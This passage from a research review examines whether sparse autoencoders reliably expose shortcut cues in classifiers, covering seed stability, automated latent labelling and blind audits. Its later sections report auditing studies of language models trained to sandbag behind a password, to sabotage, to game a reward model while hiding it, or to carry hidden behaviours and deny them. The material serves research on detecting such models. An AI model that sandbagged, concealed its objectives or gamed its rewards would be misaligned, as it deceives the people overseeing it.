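The amount of training text also changes a dictionary, even when the usual quality measures barely change. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with about 16,000 latents trained on only 5 million tokens produced reconstructions that preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference's. That share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens.

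The 29% figure looks less concerning given the seed experiments, in which two full runs shared only 30% to 42% of their latents. Those runs used other models, so they give only a rough estimate of the highest overlap to expect. Scores for removing a planted shortcut rose and fell as the amount of data increased, with no steady gain.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The varied samples gave latents that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but the random samples gave better reconstruction and higher shortcut-removal scores. An auditor who picks the data that yield the most readable latents may therefore end up with latents that are worse for intervention.

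Dictionaries also change with the kind of text they are trained on. Peng and colleagues split their training collection in several ways, such as Wikipedia-based data against everything else, and trained a 16,384-latent SAE on each part. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Some of the mismatch between SAEs would presumably also appear between two runs on the same text.

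Some evidence suggests that general dictionaries miss features specific to a narrow field. The specialised SAEs in *Decoding Dark Matter* had more latents active on the biographies than the general ones did. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* mentions a related 2025 method, SAE Boost, that trains a second SAE to correct a general SAE's errors on text from one domain. Both fit the recovery formula of Peng and colleagues, since a cue common in X-ray reports may be extremely rare on the web. But the SAE's training data made little difference in Joseph and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds.

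### Remedies

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the training loss so that general latents can't easily develop holes, which are inputs where they should fire but don't. It defines a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and trains the SAE to reconstruct each activation separately with only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first m₁ latents and "short" comes later. The first reconstruction of the word "short" can't use the "short" latent, so it can represent the initial letter only if "starts with S" fires.

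Matryoshka SAEs helped with the problems that come with larger dictionaries. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that, in the SAEBench tests on Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs showed much less absorption, splitting and combining of cues than other types. They were also among the best at removing planted shortcuts, and their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. However, the method does nothing to ensure that two training runs learn the same features.

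Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka SAE, ranked its most general latents by their effect on the language model's next-word predictions, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied only that set's encoder weights into a new SAE, reinitialized the rest, and repeated the process seven times. The sets chosen in the last two cycles shared 197 latents, out of a dictionary of about 65,000. These are not independent rediscoveries, because each cycle inherits encoder weights from the previous one. They were also selected for their effect on text prediction, so they may not include a classifier's shortcut. An auditor could rank latents by their effect on the classifier instead.

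*Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models and found that minor changes to the training data could change an SAE's dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The paper's proposed SAE reduced the instability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. This constraint creates a difficulty for audits. If every photograph with a patch also shows a benign lesion, any average of those photographs' activations contains both, and the SAE can't subtract the lesion without negative weights. The resulting direction may be the same in every run and still mix the shortcut with the task.

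Another remedy is to combine several dictionaries. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* tested two ways of combining eight SAEs. Bagging trains them from different seeds and averages their reconstructions, which amounts to pooling their latents. Boosting trains them in sequence, each on the residual left by the earlier ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a single SAE with as many latents as the eight combined. The table gives the spurious correlation removal scores after they zeroed the 20 latents most related to gender.

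| Occupations | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting has the highest score in every row, but at best it closes less than 7% of the gap to the oracle, and for professors and nurses its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the single large SAE. SHIFT scored 0.86 on the same pair by zeroing 55 latents across the whole network, whereas these SAEs covered one layer. Boosting does give later dictionaries further chances to learn a latent for a cue that the first one left in its residual.

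Bagging did worst, probably because eight seeds produce many copies of the same gender latents, so zeroing 20 leaves other copies active. The copies might help an auditor, though, because finding a cue that has a latent in all eight dictionaries doesn't depend on one seed, and an auditor who recognises the cue can zero more than 20 latents.

### Partial views or artefacts

Paulo and Belrose's results are consistent with two explanations. Each dictionary may capture only part of a larger set of real cues, so combining dictionaries would cover more of them. Alternatively, the latents may be products of the method, which could decompose the same activations in many ways, so combining dictionaries would only add more decompositions.

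The novel latents of Leask and colleagues support the first reading, since adding them to a smaller SAE improved its reconstruction. The readable latents that appeared with only one seed also support it. The meta-SAE's decompositions support the second reading, as does the finding by Korznikov and colleagues that an SAE can reconstruct synthetic activations well from directions that match almost none of the true ones. Paulo and Belrose prefer to call a dictionary a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model uses.

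Ghosh and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that changed with the seed carried little information for reconstruction or prediction. These latents clustered in small subspaces that reappeared in every run, which suggests that different runs find the same subspaces but choose different directions within them. If this holds for the cues a classifier uses, an auditor should compare and remove whole subspaces instead of single latents. But a latent that contributes little to reconstruction can still strongly affect a classifier that puts a large weight on it.

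When two dictionaries give different lists of suspected shortcuts, the estimated number still missing depends on whether the classifier uses the suspects that appear on only one list. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two catches as n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers caught and m is the number caught both times. Suppose one dictionary gives 10 suspects, another gives 8, and 4 are on both lists. If the classifier uses all of them, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two audits found 14, so about 6 are still missing. If 3 of the unshared suspects on each list are artefacts that the classifier doesn't use, the lists contain 7 and 5 real shortcuts, the estimated total is 7 × 5 / 4 = 8.75, and the audits have found 8. The formula also assumes that the two catches are independent. Two dictionaries trained on the same text will tend to find the same common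 cues and miss the same rare ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

The auditor can find out which suspected shortcuts are artefacts by editing the inputs. For example, if a telephone number at the end of a biography turned up as a suspect only with dictionary A, the auditor can delete such numbers from a set of biographies. If the classifier's answers don't change, the suspect was a false alarm. If they do, the shortcut is real, and with a linear classifier the auditor can split the change in the logit among the latents and the residual of dictionary B. A change concentrated in one of B's latents would mean that B had the cue and the matching missed it. A change spread thinly over many latents would mean that B divided the cue among them, and a change in the residual would mean that B left it out.

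## Studies of how latents are named and judged

Even when two dictionaries agree on a latent, the auditor has only a direction and a record of the inputs that activate it. Someone must still identify what those inputs have in common and judge whether the task should depend on it. In the SHIFT study, researchers did both by hand for 67 latents. This is impractical for a dictionary of 100,000, so researchers have tried using language models for both steps.

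### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source toolkit called delphi, which labels latents in four steps:

1. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens and marks the tokens on which the latent fires, with their strengths.
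3. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description, which becomes the label.
4. A language model gets the label and a new set of passages, some of which activate the latent, and has to work out which ones do. The label's score depends on how often it is right.

The last step has several versions. In detection, the scoring model judges whether whole passages fit the label. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Simulation is older and takes more compute. The model predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. When people rated 81 of the labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

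A latent that never fires in the first step gets no label. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer never fired on the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. A latent for a cue that is common only in the classifier's data could easily be among them, so an auditor should collect the examples from that data.

### Precision and recall of a label

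A label amounts to a prediction that the latent fires on inputs that match it and on no others. The label's recall is the share of the latent's active inputs that match the label. Its precision is the share of matching inputs on which the latent fires. (An audit's recall, the share of shortcuts it finds, is a separate quantity.)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, because the neuron fires on only half of the animals. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, because the neuron also fires on the cat.

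In an audit, low recall can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays by whether the patient has a tube, wire or other device in place. One portable scanner leaves a dark border on its images, and the hospital uses it mostly on wards where many patients have devices, so the border predicts the label. The dictionary has a latent that responds strongly to devices and weakly to the border. The table shows an invented sample of 10,000 X-rays.

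| X-rays | Number | Strength of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Device, no border | 300 | 3 to 9 |
| Device and border | 200 | 4 to 10 |
| Border, no device | 1,000 | 1 |
| Neither | 8,500 | 0 |

The latent's 40 strongest examples all show devices, so the language model labels it "hospital equipment". The label's recall is 100% on those examples but 33% across all 1,500 X-rays on which the latent fires, because two-thirds of them show no devices. Its precision is 100%, since the latent fires on every X-ray that shows a device.

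The auditor keeps the latent because detecting equipment is the task. If the classifier gives the latent a weight of 1, the border adds 1 to the logit for each of 1,000 patients without a device. For a patient whose logit would otherwise be zero, that raises the classifier's probability of a device from 50% to 73%. An auditor who looked at the weak activations could set those below 2 to zero, which would remove the border's effect on those 1,000 X-rays and leave the response to devices intact.

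The label would also mislead an auditor if the task were to detect pneumonia. Zeroing the latent would happen to remove the border's influence, but the auditor would record equipment as the cause. If the hospital then collected more X-rays of healthy patients with devices, a retrained classifier could still learn to rely on the border.

### Reading only the strongest activations

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels. Labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific, and worked best for rejecting passages where the latent did not fire. They were less accurate on passages where it fired weakly, and their average scores were lower. Sampling four passages from each tenth of the latent's range avoided some of these problems but sometimes gave labels too broad to mean much. With this sampling, about 27 of the 40 images in the X-ray example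 would show a border and no device, and the labeller would have a fair chance of noticing this.

Weak activations may also be harder to describe because the latent mixes several things. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same kind of sampling and found that labels for SAE latents lost more accuracy at low activation strengths than labels for transcoder latents.

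Many scoring methods repeat the mistake because they oversample strong activations. Oikarinen and colleagues damaged correct labels by either deleting half of the matching inputs or adding as many wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed, among them ordinary correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall (and would be 0.5 for "hospital equipment"). Recall never fell when they added wrong matches. Correlation failed when half of the test inputs were strong activations and half were random, which is the usual design for simulation. Latents fire so rarely that a random sample contains few of the inputs that would expose an over-broad label.

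*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a language model latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. An auditor using that label would expect the latent to matter on inputs where it does not fire.

In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a language model checks a label against four passages on which the latent is active and four on which it isn't. The score is zero if the label fails on all four of either kind. If the active images in the X-ray example came from the latent's whole range, all four would show a device only about 1% of the time, so this test would very probably expose the flaw in the label. But if the border accounted for 5% of the active images, four examples would miss it 81% of the time.

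*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, still filters latents with a prompt that treats the strongest span in each example as the primary evidence. Under the same prompt, a label that lists unrelated meanings gets a low score. This makes sense for building a collection of clean latents, but in an audit, a latent that responds to both devices and a scanner border is one the auditor most needs to see.

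### Accurate labels on unreliable latents

A label can also describe a latent's examples correctly and still overstate how reliably the latent activates on similar text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it for ten new ones like them, and counted how many activated the latent. They used no label, so a badly worded one couldn't distort the result. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

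To check that the new passages were similar to the latents' own examples, the researchers showed people 62 passages that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated text. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. The problem affects about 6% of well-labelled latents, but the researchers could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled, because the rest fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened passages. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which fits the finding that larger SAEs have more absorption.

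*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in TopK SAEs, latents that look interpretable on their strongest examples can stop firing when someone rephrases the text without changing its meaning. These failures are concentrated in rare latents and in latents whose activations are close to the cutoff for the k strongest. An auditor who zeroes a correctly named shortcut latent may therefore remove the shortcut from one phrasing of a biography but not another.

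### How far to trust a label's score

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors with thousands of latents a reason not to read only those with high label scores, though doing so might save time. The researchers scored about 250 latents per experiment while varying one part of the procedure at a time, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation came from these differences, and values near zero mean that the scores are mostly noise.

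For Pythia-160M, the consistency of latents' scores across random samples of activating examples was −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. The ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as chance would predict, except with fuzzing. Average scores hardly changed, so looking only at the average would miss the problem. When the label was reworded and the examples stayed the same, scores were much more consistent for simulation (0.86) and detection (0.82). The scores do respond to what a label means, but they depend heavily on which examples the researcher draws. The study didn't test whether the scores are right.

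The test examples can also contain a shortcut. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled dictionaries. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the latent's strongest token was exactly in the centre. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, regardless of the label, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over passages that do and don't activate the latent. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

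Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. A simpler rule that only counts the marks, and depends less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9%. Chen also found that in the current version of delphi, the labelling model has already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent.

This doesn't show that the language models relied on the centre rule. In the 16 cases per model where the rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely followed it, though 16 cases are too few to be conclusive. Chen also tested a commercial scoring model on passages cut at random positions, which removes the centre cue. The correlation between its scores and the latents' real strengths was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels carry information. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little to an auditor who doesn't know what a rule that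 ignores the label would score on the same passages.

### Language models as judges of relevance

After naming a latent, an auditor has to decide whether it is relevant to the task. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make this decision in their spurious correlation removal benchmark. For each latent, they gave the model the five passages, out of 10,000 random web texts, that activated it most strongly, and the five tokens whose probability it raised most. The model then rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the latent was related to each concept on a list.

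The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the judge's prompt where its labels differed from theirs. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, these values correspond to 72% and 79% agreement. They are probably too high, because the researchers tuned the prompt on the same examples. The judge typically erred by rating related latents as unrelated, which removes legitimate cues when the rule is to zero everything unrelated to the task.

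The judge rated most of the latents that the researchers had selected with gender labels as interpretable. Across SAEs, removal scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so a researcher comparing SAEs can usually skip the judge and get a similar ranking.

Neither result shows that the judge can find a shortcut. The 0.81 correlation compares whole SAEs, not decisions about single latents, and it would be 1 if the judge let every latent through. The standard for "interpretable" was low, since a score of 1 requires only that single tokens be distantly related to the concept's general domain. The data also contained only two strong cues, and the judge's list included both.

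That list is also a fixed list of concepts. The prompt's worked example is a latent that fires on words about television and radio. The example's list has gender and seven occupations, including filmmaker but not journalist, and the model answer rates the latent 4 for filmmaker and 0 for everything else. A judge that follows this example will fit an unexpected cue into the nearest available category. If no category fits and the latent seems incoherent, the prompt tells the judge to call it unrelated to all of them.

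### Whether well-labelled latents are more useful

Label scores would still be a useful filter if the latents that are easiest to describe also influenced the model most. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they measured how well labels predicted where latents fire and how well the latents worked for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, to push the text towards the latent's concept. A language model rated the steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and whether it still followed the instruction.

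In roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs on which the two measures agree minus the share on which they disagree, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54, at about 50 active latents per token) and absent or slightly negative among the densest.

Next, the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised steering scores by about 52% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance fell to τ = 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

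This is indirect evidence about audits, since it averages over 100 latents per SAE, and adding a direction while a model generates text is different from removing one from a classifier. Paulo and colleagues found similar results for single latents. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but increasing its activation made the model write words about reputation. More generally, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly clearer effects on the output. An auditor who starts by discarding badly labelled latents could therefore miss an influential shortcut.

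### Cues without a name and cues in dispute

The studies above mostly concern cues that people can recognise once they see them, and none tests cues that people can't see or name. Suppose a scanner adds a faint grain to its images, and in a sample of 10,000 chest X-rays a latent fires on exactly the 1,000 from that scanner. The latent's strongest examples look like ordinary chest X-rays, so the labeller writes "chest X-ray". This label has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. A test that includes inactive images will reveal the low precision, but it won't supply a better label.

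The auditor can compare the latent with whatever the hospital recorded about each image, such as the ward and date. This would identify the scanner if that was recorded too. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a formal version of this approach, giving each latent the property with the highest F1 from a set of candidates. Both methods can only give names from a list that existed before the audit. Zech and colleagues found their inverted colours by looking, which wouldn't work for grain that nobody can see.

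When an auditor can't name an influential latent, keeping it may preserve a scanner shortcut, but zeroing it may remove an early sign of disease that radiologists have no word for. Smoothing the images and checking whether the latent switches off could show whether it responds to grain, but only an auditor who already suspects grain would try this. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on concepts people can name may overlook important latents. A dictionary can reveal a cue without the auditor's help, but the auditor still needs a name for it, or at least a suspicion of what it is, before it can become a finding.

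Careful auditors can agree on a latent's label and effect but disagree about whether it is a shortcut, because that depends on the classifier's task. For example, a skin lesion classifier might have a latent for wrinkled skin, which indicates age. Older people get more skin cancer, so the cue would probably help at every clinic. Age is a shortcut if the classifier is supposed to judge the lesion alone, but a legitimate cue if it is supposed to estimate the patient's risk. A language model would apply one answer consistently, but that answer would come from whoever wrote the task description in its prompt.

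## Audits in which the fault was not given in advance

Most of the experiments so far began from a known shortcut, so they can't measure an audit's recall. Measuring recall requires a test in which the auditor isn't told the shortcut in advance.

### How researchers build a blind test

Knowing the fault in advance makes a large difference even with simpler tools. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), participants saw explanations of classifiers' decisions and rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious signal. Participants who didn't know about the signal did not conclusively reject those classifiers with any explanation method. Among those who did know, only users of TCAV, which tests a concept the user supplies, rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches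 a more hopeful conclusion about some explanation methods. It scores them by comparing their explanations of models with and without a spurious cue, so the scorer doesn't need to know the cue but does need a clean model.

Testing auditors on clean models also reveals which ones suspect every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used clean models in a game between two teams. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do during a test.

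- The red team trained five language models. Two of them underperformed on some tasks unless a password appeared in the prompt.
- Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which proved that the fault was real.
- The three clean models could lose no more than five points on any task, but the red team was free to give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.
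- The blue team didn't know how anyone had trained the models. It had 160 person-hours to say how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tasks.
- To win, the blue team had to put every sandbagger at 90% or higher and every clean model at 50% or lower, with evidence that a referee could follow.

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, a recall of 50%, and flagged all three clean models. Flagging all five models without examining them would have caught both sandbaggers with no more false alarms. In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. After the game, knowing which models were sandbaggers, the researchers also tried SAEs, which showed some promise but gave no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with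 them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also audited five models, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, but got the opposite result. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both benign ones. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

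Both tests are too small to give a rate. An auditor who raises no false alarms on two clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. With no false alarms on ten clean models, the upper limit would be 26%.

### Cues in data that nobody had altered

Researchers can also look for shortcuts that nobody planted. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, as part of a larger comparison of probes. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose among five ordinary kinds of probe, then repeated the choice with probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added. They chose an SAE probe in 14 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC on test data. SAE probes also didn't help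 when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

The researchers then looked at what the latents had picked up. For each task, they found the single latent that best predicted the label and had a language model describe it. Some of these latents had little to do with the task:

- For telling AI-written text from human text, the best latent had an AUC of 0.82 and fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the data set were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.
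- One latent separated the classes almost perfectly in four data sets, three of them made from news articles. The researchers concluded that it was classifying by the length of the text.
- A latent for strings of numbers had an AUC of 0.78 for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency.
- A latent for questions beginning with "Why?" had an AUC of 0.95 for texts about causes. The researchers list it as potentially spurious, though someone who wants to find questions about causes might be happy to keep it.

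The automatic descriptions of the full-stop and length latents would have misled an auditor. The first was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", and the second mentioned mathematical and programming notation. The researchers identified the full stops by looking at where the first latent fired and then counting the last tokens of the texts.

The researchers then checked whether they had needed the SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe for the AI-text task over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens on which it responded most strongly. Most of the top ten contain a full stop, so the probe points to the same cue. But the researchers already knew about the full stops, which made the list easier to interpret. The list also includes the letter Q and the marker for the start of a text, and nobody has tested whether someone who didn't already know about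 the full stops would have reached the right explanation from it.

The second finding concerned wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." A logistic regression probe flagged the same sentence. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their majority disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels, whereas native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with 13%. On the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. However, the vote is an imperfect standard of grammaticality. One of the five sentences on which the latent fired most strongly ends "and seduce Ishtar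 he did", which is unusual but correct English.

These results do not measure recall, because nobody knows how many misleading cues the 113 data sets contain. They show that a cue predicts the label, but not that a classifier relies on it.

The researchers also tried removing suspect latents in three tasks, by having a language model rank eight latents by relevance and building probes from only the highest-ranked ones. This modestly improved results on altered data in two tasks, and the third needed all eight. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the altered data were French translations. The latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The latent that the language model ranked last, described as laboratory equipment, did slightly better in French, at 0.65. The researchers didn't establish why. Discarding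 a latent because of its description may remove one of the few that still work, or one that tracks another flaw in the test set.

### Whether SAEs are better at finding concepts than at using them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that results like these have misled people about what SAEs are for. They divide tasks by whether the researcher names the concept at the start. Simple methods do better than SAEs when the concept is named, as in detecting a given concept or steering a model towards one. For detection, they reason that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. Google DeepMind's comparison on harmful intent is another of these results.

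The other kind of task is to list the concepts that have some property. In an earlier study, the same five authors trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, kept the latents that predicted an outcome and had a language model describe them. For news headlines, the outcome was reader engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Similarly, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, report that when comparing collections of documents, their SAE method found larger differences than language models did, at a half to an eighth of the cost, and identified biases more reliably.

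The argument doesn't conflict with the main result of Kantamneni and colleagues, because all 113 tasks named the concept. But nobody was looking for the full stop, so finding it was discovery, and on discovery the two papers differ. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that a simple probe would have been enough, while Peng, Movva and colleagues cite comparisons in which SAEs found more than simple methods did.

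Part of the disagreement may come from how many cues there are to find. A logistic regression probe adds all the cues into one score. If a final full stop raises the score by 6 and a second shortcut raises it by 2, the top of the token list will be all punctuation, and an auditor will find the second shortcut only by removing the first and looking again. A dictionary can list both at once. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this as a theoretical advantage of SAEs, and they also mention a practical one, that public websites already provide labelled latents. Their AI-text example has one dominant cue, which is the easiest case for the simple probe.

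Peng, Movva and colleagues also explain why unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. If the concept doesn't predict the outcome, they drop it. This check removes false alarms, but it can't find concepts that no latent suggested. The position paper makes a good case for using a dictionary to collect candidate shortcuts, but it leaves open what share of the real shortcuts the dictionary will suggest.

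### Language models with a hidden behaviour

The closest thing to a blind test of SAEs comes from language models that researchers have trained to misbehave. In 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks trained a model to give answers that its scoring system would rate highly, even when the rating was mistaken, and to conceal that it was doing this. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

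Results from four teams can't show how much each tool contributed, and a team that knows the answer can't play again, so researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fix on their first idea, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were both key to winning. In one case, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. The researchers caution that they developed the agent on the same game they tested it on.

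Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of tests in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

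With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were ways of prompting at scale, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies:

- Having the model continue raw text outside the chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message gave 53.2%.
- Forcing the first words of its reply gave 51.6%.

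SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model. Their best case was a model trained on documents that described it as sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, which returned latents for AI governance and criticism of government. Since the researchers picked this example from 56 models, luck may account for some of the difference. On the same model, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language succeeded in 14.

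In a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE found a latent for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed that the model cheats. Evidence that would confirm the right hypothesis is not always enough to suggest it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

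For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through each model, listed the 50 strongest latents at each token and had a language model discard the tokens whose latents had no common theme. These prompts may never trigger the latents connected with a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations, so the tool could miss it.

Interpretability tools may look more useful in the earlier Anthropic game because of how its model was trained. *AuditBench* took from that game the idea of training models on documents that describe the behaviour. On the models trained this way, when the training against confession was weaker, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confession, or on models trained on examples of the behaviour instead, the tools gave no gain or lowered the success rate.

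### Open-ended methods without a dictionary

An auditor can also draw the list of concepts from descriptions of what the classifier responds to. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this for sound, without access to the classifier's internals.

1. They divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of pieces and record how the classifier's output changes. This shows which pieces matter most.
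2. They keep the top 10% of the pieces and have six audio-language models describe what they hear.
3. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings from a class and proposes five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others.
4. They keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

They tested the method on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target sound with the second sound and another on recordings without it. The table shows the classifiers trained with the second sound. Recall here is the average of a classifier's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings, so guessing would give 0.5.

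| Target and shortcut | Recall with the shortcut | Recall without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |

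Removing the second sound significantly lowered recall for four classifiers, so they had learned the shortcut. The dog classifier had not, so it served as an extra control. The method named three of the four learned shortcuts and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. Three out of four is compatible with the method having a true recall anywhere from 19% to 99%.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they scored a clean classifier only on whether its list included the target sound. The clean applause classifier passed with a list that also contained "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". They attribute "explosion" to audio models confusing applause with explosions. They count crowd noise as an unexpected discovery and think it is a real cue, because 21 of the 30 applause recordings have crowd-related tags. That may be right, but they didn't compare the classifier's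 accuracy with and without crowd noise, as they did for the planted sounds. If an auditor had reported all three as shortcuts, at least one would have been a false alarm.

The method can find only cues that occur at particular moments. It would probably miss a faint hiss that runs throughout every recording of one class, though a dictionary might have a latent for it.

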